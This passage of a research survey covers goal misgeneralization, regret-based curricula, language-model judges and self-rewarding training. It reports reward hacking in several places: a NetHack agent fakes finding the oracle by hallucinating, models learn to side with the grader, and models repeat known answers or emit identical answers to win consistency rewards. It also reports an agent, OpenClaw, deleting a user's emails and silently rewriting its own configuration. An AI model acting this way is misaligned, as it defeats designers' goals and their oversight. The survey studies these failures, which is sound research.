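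They call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, meaning that the curriculum makes training situations differ from those in real use. It causes trouble only when the student can't observe the relevant fact. If the student could see the ice, it could learn to drive differently on icy and dry roads, however often it practised on each.

Their first experiment shows how the odds matter. A student walks through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of them is right in any level, and it can't tell which. The right apple is worth 3 and the right banana 10, and in reality the apple is right 70% of the time. The two choices are worth:

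apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

The student should always eat the banana. Now suppose the curriculum makes the apple right in 90% of levels. In training, the apple is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average and the banana 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the student learns to eat the apple. In real use, where the apple is right 70% of the time, it then earns 2.1 instead of 3.0, a loss of 30%. The student learns the wrong choice whenever the apple is right in more than 10/13 of training levels, or about 77%, which is 7 percentage points above the true odds.

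A teacher that chooses levels for high regret tends to shift the odds of which fruit is right. While the student eats bananas, its regret is 3 on levels where the apple is right and 0 elsewhere, so the teacher supplies apple levels. Once the student switches to apples, its regret is 10 on levels where the banana is right, so the teacher switches to banana levels. Jiang and colleagues saw the odds swing back and forth this way with level replay, which did worse than choosing levels at random.

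The simple correction is to let the curriculum control the number of rooms but always draw the right fruit at the true odds. This worked best in the fruit task, but it would leave the car with little practice on ice, because the curriculum could no longer make ice more common in training.

Jiang and colleagues' fuller method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy roads but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step it does the following:

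1. The student chooses an action based on what it has observed on the teacher's road.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed. It then redraws the ice at the true odds, given what the student has seen so far.
3. The second simulator carries out the action, and the student learns from the reward and next state that result.

The car therefore gets into the situations that icy roads produce, while its estimate of what will happen next reflects how common ice really is. The researchers proved that if a student learns the best policy from this data, that policy is also the best under the true odds in every situation the training covers.

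They trained cars for roads that were about 6% icy on average, then tested them on Formula 1 tracks. The table gives the average return over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Level replay | Level replay with true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simple correction in ordinary conditions and much better on very icy tracks. Uncorrected level replay came last in every comparison. Contrary to what the opening example suggests, its curriculum contained too little ice, even though a designer might have expected the teacher to concentrate on dangerous roads. The researchers suggest this is likely because dry tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret.

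SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state, and it needs the true odds or an estimate of them from real data. It also assumes that the curriculum never completely drops a situation that occurs in real use, because it can correct how common a situation seems but can't teach the student about one it never meets. Beukman and colleagues point out that a teacher that seeks regret may drop such situations, as theirs did when it stopped choosing ordinary mazes.

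## Partial-progress proxies that fail in new environments

When an agent misgeneralizes, the proxy it keeps pursuing is often a step toward the goal, such as picking up a key. Reinforcement learning gives this step value even if nobody rewards it directly, because an agent holding the key is closer to the reward than one without it.

The value an agent assigns to an intermediate step is correct as long as the step leads to the goal. Consider a maze with 3 keys and 10 locked chests, where opening a chest earns 1 and uses up a key. Every key opens a chest, so an agent that treats each new key as progress does well. With 10 keys and 3 chests, only three of the keys can earn anything, but the agent may still try to collect all ten.

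The designer's reward is correct in both mazes, so the failure is entirely a mismatch between that reward and the agent's own measure of progress. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it only prevents harm from bonuses the designer adds, and the designer added none here.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

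The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, which varied in almost everything except that the coin was always at the right end. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often, and doing so in more levels reduced the failures further.

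In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Even when the cheese's position varied within an area around the corner during training, the mouse relied on the location until that area was quite large.

### More keys than chests

In the keys-and-chests experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them.

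Collecting keys never matched the reward exactly, unlike the position of the coin, because the agent also had to visit chests. The agent still learned to collect keys, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because they occurred more often than rewards.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the rules and layout stay the same but the agent runs for longer. In a grid world, the agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield earns no points, but if a monster hits an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are useful, and then ran it for 200 steps.

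By that point the agent had often destroyed every monster, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps had practised after the monsters were gone, and they collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. The first agent had created the new situation by succeeding, and agents that run for a long time are likely to create others that short training episodes never reach.

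### How training breaks a tie

If two policies earn the same reward in training, the reward can't decide between them. Langosco and colleagues expect the learning process to favour whichever depends on simpler features or pays off more often. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed an idealized version in which a model chooses among fixed policies. Each policy has a score, and a higher score makes the model more likely to choose it. Training changes the score of policy i at the rate

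wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here wᵢ is the current probability of choosing the policy, rᵢ is its average reward, and r̄ is the average reward over all the policies. Suppose that running right and seeking the coin both earn 10 and a third policy earns 0. If running right starts with a probability of 0.3 and seeking the coin with 0.1, the score for running right at first rises three times as fast. Training therefore widens its initial lead, even though both policies earn the same reward. A real network doesn't choose from a fixed set of policies, so this example illustrates the tendency without measuring its size.

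### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how training could break the tie in favour of the intended goal. They define a *proxy goal* as a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, but for very different behaviour in some new ones. They then sort levels into two kinds:

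- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount C.

If a mouse's proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner doesn't distinguish that goal from the intended goal of reaching the cheese. Moving the cheese elsewhere usually does, unless the cheese lies on the only route to the corner.

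Suppose that 1 training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and that reaching the cheese earns 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return of

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

| Policy | Average return in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.000 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.999 | 1 |

In practice, training stops short of the best possible policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, either mouse is good enough. Training also provides little evidence against going to the corner, since a batch of 256 random levels has a 77% chance of containing none that distinguish the two mice. But if nine in ten levels distinguish them after training, the mouse that goes to the corner earns an average reward of only 0.1.

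The mouse's regret is 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on the rare ones, so a teacher that looks for high regret keeps supplying the rare ones until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Looking for the lowest return instead would not be safe, because some levels offer little reward even to the best policy. The researchers show that such a teacher can still leave the agent with the wrong goal.

### What the two theorems prove

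The first theorem covers training on average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share afterwards, and ε how far below the best average return training may stop. If α is at most ε, some policy passes training, then pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC of the best true return.

Any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on every mix of levels, by the second theorem. The proof requires that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally on every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε on each level, and therefore at most ε on any mix.

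The first theorem shows that the wrong policy can pass, but not that training will find it. A policy that maximized average return exactly would go to the cheese even if only one level in a million required it. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because coming within 0.01 of the best on every level is much harder than on average. The theorems therefore don't show which kind of training gives a better agent for the same amount of computing.

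The second guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe everything that matters. The bound then grows by the lowest worst-case regret any policy can reach, so the regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues found with their T-mazes can still occur.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before an agent trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the true goal.

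| Environment | Proxy goal | Ordinary training levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had kept their skills. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is evidently not enough in every environment.

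The regret-based agents used either robust level replay or ACCEL, which edits stored levels. Each method had two versions. One calculated regret from the true best return, which a graph algorithm found for every maze. The other used the best return that any attempt on the level had earned so far.

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. ACCEL with the true best return learned the true goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. The other methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Level replay can only replay levels it has already drawn at random, so it may find too few distinguishing levels to store.

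The worst failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the estimated best return did worse than training on random levels. Suppose a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests allows a return of 3, but the student opens one chest on average and has never opened more than one. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. In an ordinary maze where it once opened three chests and now averages two, its estimated regret is 1, so the teacher picks the ordinary maze. ACCEL then fills its store with variations on the levels it picks, which may be why the bad estimates hurt it more than they hurt level replay.

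### What regret-based training needs

The researchers could calculate the true best return because the mazes were small. Mitsides and colleagues point out that this is infeasible in complex environments. ACCEL's success at 1 level in 100,000 therefore shows how well regret could work with a perfect estimate. Of the three conditions the argument depends on, the experiments tested the need for a usable estimate most directly.

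The training space also has to contain distinguishing levels, or the teacher has to be able to build them, for example by moving the cheese and not only the walls. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, ACCEL learned the true goal even though it started with no distinguishing levels.

If no available situation separates the two goals, regret is no more informative than average return. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training method that guarantees only good performance in training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

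Barzdukas and colleagues built language models to demonstrate how severe the result can be. They labelled identical multiple-choice questions either A or B and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions but fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, because the model had learned to act as Alice. The researchers planted this failure deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise naturally, but it does show that a model can succeed on one set of tasks while failing completely on another that is just as easy.

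*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) examines a more natural confound, a biased training set in which the correct choice is always option A. The reward always goes to the correct answer, but the language model learns to choose answers by their position.

Designers can add variety to training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but they have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the features of the world that stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic. A regret-seeking teacher can choose some of the variations for the designers, but only among the features it is able to change.

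The last condition is that the written reward is right on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, where the teacher would make matters worse. If a mistake in the reward affects 1 level in 1,000, an agent trained on random levels loses almost no reward by ignoring it. A teacher that selects levels for high regret may concentrate on that level until the agent has learned the mistake. Regret-based training can thus bring the agent's measure closer to the written reward while moving its behaviour further from what the designer meant.

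*CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that first trained with the coin always on the right, then continued to learn on the test levels without any information about reward. The paper reports that this agent generalized to the intended goal. But the method needs access to the new levels, so it can't help with situations that nobody has foreseen.

### Goals or habits

Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness only by whether an agent acts as if it had a goal, so their definition does not establish that the CoinRun agent "wants" to reach the end of the level. They compare two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is heading for some rewarding state, or it is following a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. They checked the definition on artificial paths in a grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed,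 and a path that imitated a memorized route breaking down had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require an internal goal either. The agent's behaviour in the new setting must amount to doing some other task well, and the agent must be capable of the intended task there, perhaps after a little retraining. This distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it doesn't settle which of several descriptions of the agent's behaviour will predict what it does next.

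"Go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" fit the CoinRun agent's training equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "keep moving right" was the better description. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's behavior and its reward estimates therefore followed different proxies for reaching the coin.

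Describing an agent by its preferences can still be useful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them with a second object afterwards. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and gave every object a score for each agent:

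probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs of objects predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to choose between objects in this way during training, so their choices could easily have been inconsistent. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

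Brown and Young then predicted agents' preferences from their training history alone. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. But the details may not carry over to other settings. Their agents usually generalized by shape more than by colour, while an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues favoured colour. It had learned to find a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also tested only one kind of network and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training history.

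An agent that misunderstands its surroundings can also appear to have the wrong goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, navigated text-based grid worlds. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The effect was mild, since about 97% of its moves were optimal and it nearly always reached the goal. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during its earlier training.

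In grids without keys, a second network was trained to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The reconstructions are rough, but they suggest that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. A better map would fix such errors, but it would only help an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more efficiently.

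One way to tell a goal from a habit is to change what the agent believes and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether language models pursue whatever they think their grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. A model with a fixed habit should write much the same code in both cases, while a model that seeks reward should use whichever style it believes the grader prefers.

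In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, the tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning. Designers need to know about this tendency to predict what such a model will do. A habit of skipping difficult software tests, for instance, should show up wherever there are difficult tests, so ordinary evaluation can find it. But a model that follows the grader may behave well in every evaluation and change only when it believes the grading has changed.

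## Language models as judges of an agent's progress

Designers use language models to write an agent's bonus, choose its goals and grade its answers, and some models grade their own answers. A language model can consider what an observation means, which prediction error and visit counts don't measure. A curiosity formula may treat a new pattern on a wall much like a new door, while a model trained on human writing can identify which one probably leads somewhere. But the model's judgement is a proxy for what the designer wants, and an agent trained on it can exploit its mistakes.

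### Turning preferences into a bonus

*Motif* describes a way to reward an agent for events that a language model finds promising. The researchers tested it in 2023 on NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and a new layout every time. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game shows a short message such as "The door opens." The method has three steps:

1. The researchers take messages from games that agents of varying skill have played and form 500,000 pairs. A language model, Llama 2 70B, picks the message in each pair that suggests better play, or neither.
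2. A small network learns a score for each message from these choices, using the formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' preferences. If one message scores 2 points more than another, the language model should prefer it about 88% of the time.
3. A new agent plays the game and receives a message's score as a bonus if it is in the top half of scores. The bonus shrinks with the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in that game, so the second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first.

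The language model never plays the game or sees the screen. Even so, an agent trained on this bonus alone got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The researchers think this is partly because the bonus rewards events that usually come before progress, such as opening a door.

In one respect, agents trained on the bonus also played more like people than agents trained on the score did. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the bonus, although the rate for the bonus varied widely between runs.

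The language model favoured handling armour and weapons, which the agent had no action for. Without the rule that shrinks repeated bonuses, the agent got stuck in endless loops trying to handle them. When the researchers told the language model to prefer combat, the agent killed 150% more monsters, but the bonus also began to reward attacks on the pet.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent received a reward of 50 for finding it and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With both the bonus and the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

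When the researchers watched it play, however, they saw that it almost never left the first level. Instead, it did the following:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. In this state, monsters look like characters from other parts of the game.
3. It found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first.
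4. If the agent survived and was still hallucinating, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it declared the task complete.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. The researchers call the problem *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards each lead to aligned behaviour alone but to misaligned behaviour when combined. By their account, the bonus gave the agent new abilities, which it used to exploit the task reward. The task reward also had 100 times the weight of the bonus, so training would strongly reinforce the trick once the agent found it.

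The experiment doesn't fully support the claim that each reward is safe alone. The agent with only the task reward made no progress, so it never had a choice between the intended route and the exploit. A more capable agent might have found the same exploit without the bonus. The flaw was in the reward as written, so a shaping guarantee would not have fixed it.

The researchers then reworded the prompt that asked the language model for its preferences. The new prompt meant almost the same thing, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained with the resulting bonus went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The two prompts made no significant difference on the ordinary task of maximizing the game score, so a designer who compared them only on that task would not have learned that the rewording could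 change the agent's behavior.

Closing the loophole in the written reward is a more reliable fix than looking for a wording that happens to work. When success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, the agent with both rewards could still find the oracle, though less often. But the researchers knew to add this condition only because they had watched the agent play.

Using a larger language model did not remove the problem either. Agents completed the original oracle task much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter model than with those from the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions. But with the default prompt, the agent using the largest model's preferences succeeded mainly by hallucinating, so its higher success rate did not indicate better behaviour.

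### Choosing tasks that people would find interesting

A language model can also judge which tasks are worth practising. Curricula based on learning progress have trouble with this because an agent can keep making progress on trivial tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly learns to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations, even though learning another one is hardly worthwhile.

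OMNI first computes a learning-progress score from the absolute change in the agent's success rate, as MAGELLAN does. It then gives a language model the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to predict which others a person would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. They used 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring variations (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. In the table, a task is learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

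| How tasks were chosen | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The agent learned more tasks overall with the language model's help, even though the curriculum mostly avoided the boring ones. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks described in words, the agent learned 8 tasks with this help, 4 when the curriculum used learning progress alone, and 1 when it chose tasks at random.

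The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and the language model did almost as well as a judge that followed their list. This shows that it could recognize repetition. In further tests, it also recognized combined tasks and the same task under another name. Judging whether a new kind of task is worth learning is harder, and the researchers had no list to check those judgments against.

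In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent the tasks and write the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. For the task of slicing a potato with a knife, the code required the agent to see the potato, see the knife and end up with a sliced potato. The code did not check that the agent had used the knife, so it relied on the simulator to rule out other ways of slicing. When a language model writes both the task and the test, a mismatch between them can mislead the agent even if the task is good.

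*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second judgement after a task has been written. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in an archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. The reasoning is that models can often evaluate a solution more easily than they can produce a good one. The comparison guards against repetition, but both judgements still depend on a language model's assessment of what is interesting.

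### How models' goals compare with people's

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people and five language models from 2025 chose goals, running each model 50 times. One model, Centaur, had been trained on psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour.

The task was a game about brewing potions. At each turn, the player chose one of six potions and then picked two or four ingredients in order, and the game showed whether the recipe was right. After a short practice, players had 144 turns with a free choice of potion, followed by a surprise test on all six. Nobody had offered them anything for learning the recipes.

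| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct on surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety of potions (maximum 1.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

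The last column is the entropy of the player's choices, which is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one of the six recipes. People tended to work through the potions and then practise them in turn.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, because the models collected positive feedback without learning much. If progress had been measured by success during free choice, GPT-5 would have ranked first among all players, well ahead of the people who learned nearly three times as much. But the players were not told to learn every recipe, so repeating a known one was not clearly wrong, and the results show the models' default behaviour rather than their ability.

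Gemini was the exception, choosing two-ingredient potions and repeating its last choice about as often as people did, and learning far more. Its choices still differed from people's because they were less varied and rarely tested recipes in a systematic order. These differences may not matter to a designer who wants an agent to learn a lot, and Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that matching people is not always desirable.

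Asking the models to reason step by step helped somewhat. GPT-5's test score rose from 22% to 32%, and Gemini's reached 100%. Telling them to act like the student participants had little effect. Claude's success during free choice rose from 7% to 45% when the task used acrobatic moves instead of potions. The researchers also connected a newer model, GPT-5.4, to the online game that people had played, and their conclusions did not change.

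These results don't directly contradict OMNI's, because OMNI instructed its language model to help an agent learn as many different skills as possible and showed it what the agent could already do. In the potion game, the models had no instructions on whether variety mattered. A designer who uses a language model to choose goals should therefore state the purpose and measure what the agent has learned with a separate test.

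### Is open-endedness necessary, and is it safe?

The hope that language models can choose worthwhile goals is part of a larger argument, made by Hughes and colleagues, that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, such a system would perform a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it would have to discover things that people do not know. Training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to be enough. The system would have to form its own explanations, test them against evidence and refine them.

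Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. It kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but only in Go. The researchers expect language models to help extend this kind of discovery to wider fields, because the models have learned from human data what people find interesting.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, start from the same definition of open-endedness. Since harder-to-predict products always lie ahead, they conclude that a safety check cannot be done once and for all. They define the risk of a future product as

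risk = expected harm, given what the observer knows at time t

A product passes if its risk is at most some limit ε. The system may make a product that passes today and later make one that exceeds the limit.

Unpredictability alone does not make a system harmful. A system that kept producing surprising Go moves, for example, would hurt nobody. Sheth and colleagues note that loss of alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Learnability also offers some reassurance, because an observer who keeps watching a learnable system gets better at predicting it, so repeated checks can catch things that a single check would miss. But this works only if the checks keep pace with the system, and Hughes and colleagues point out that a superhuman system might go on finding new things after people could no longer follow them.

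Sheth and colleagues support their case with reports about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent built on a language model. In one incident, it began deleting a user's emails after compressing its memory and losing an instruction to ask first. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The first incident could happen to any agent that works for a long time, even on a fixed task. The second is closer to the problem of open-endedness, because the agent was changing the instructions that guided its later behaviour.

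The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Hughes and colleagues also want people to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that is understandable and beneficial, and they argue that research on these systems is essential for deploying autonomous AI safely. They differ mainly on timing from Sheth and colleagues, who are inconsistent about it. In their abstract, Sheth and colleagues ask for the risks to be examined before large-scale deployment, which is compatible with building such systems for research. In their statement of the position, they ask for this before further development, which would delay some of the research that Hughes and colleagues consider necessary.

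### Rewarding agreement and confidence

When a language model grades itself, it no longer needs an outside judge. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so someone has to know the correct answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces them with a vote:

1. The model answers the same question many times.
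2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The model trains on these rewards as if the label were correct.

The method can train on test questions because it never needs their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the method raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 66.4% to 85.2% on a standard set of 500 problems.

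Other methods reward the model's own confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several formulas, of which one of the simplest is

r = (1/T) · Σ log(probability of each token)

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model writes, and T is their number. The reward is about −0.11 if the model gave each token a probability of 0.9, and about −0.69 if it gave each one 0.5. A confident wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward than a hesitant correct one. This resembles the rewards that kept agents in dark rooms, except that the model is predicting its own words.

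Rewards based on votes or confidence scores depend on the model being right more often when it is consistent or sure. This is often true before training, but neither reward keeps it true as training makes the model more consistent.

### When the popular answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and each right answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.6. Training subtracts this average from each reward, leaving 0.4 for each wrong answer and -0.6 for each right one. This makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer and less likely to give the right one.

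If each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, the share of wrong answers changes like this:

| Round | Wrong answers with the vote as reward | Wrong answers with the true answer as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 31% |
| 5 | 92% | 16% |
| 10 | 99% | 3% |

Once all attempts agree, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, with this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same process would have made the model almost always correct.

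Luck can change the outcome because the vote uses a limited number of attempts. With 32 attempts and a 40% chance of being right each time, the right answer still wins outright about 9% of the time. With the same number of attempts, a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time gets a wrong label about 9% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the field lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

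### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 attempts per question. They used three sets of mathematics problems and tested the model on competition problems outside all three. The model's accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the sets, that peak matched the one from training on the true answers.

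On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy rose just as fast at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached by training on true answers, and then collapsed. As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward for agreement jumped. The model was now writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

After the collapse, the model exploits the reward by getting full marks without attempting the problem, whereas in the 60/40 example it attempts the problem and training reinforces its mistake. Shafayat and colleagues note that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy under this reward, so longer training brings the model closer to that policy unless solving the problems is easier.

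*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, its reasoning contained the right formula. The model gave 0 as its final answer to both questions, but received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

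He et al. found that performance rose and then fell across the self-generated rewards they tested. The timing depended mainly on the model's state before training, and less on engineering choices. They attribute this to *sharpening*, in which training strengthens the preferences a model starts with. Sharpening helps when the answers a model is confident about tend to be correct, and hurts when they tend to be wrong. They also found that the number of training steps before performance collapses predicts how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

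In experiments by He and colleagues, training on small sets of questions did not lead to collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. They suspect that a model soon answers so few questions consistently, after which the reward stops changing it. A large set continues to include questions that the model answers inconsistently, and giving the same answer to every question is a simple way to become consistent.

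### Why many wrong votes do little harm

The 60/40 example treats each question separately, but a model trains on many questions at once and uses the same network for all of them. Wilson and colleagues found that, with typical numbers of questions per training step, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions account for the rest. Wrong labels therefore do little damage unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

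Random errors show why. Suppose that a fraction ε of the rewards are flipped at random, so that 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. If the correct reward is r, the average reward becomes

(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)·r + ε

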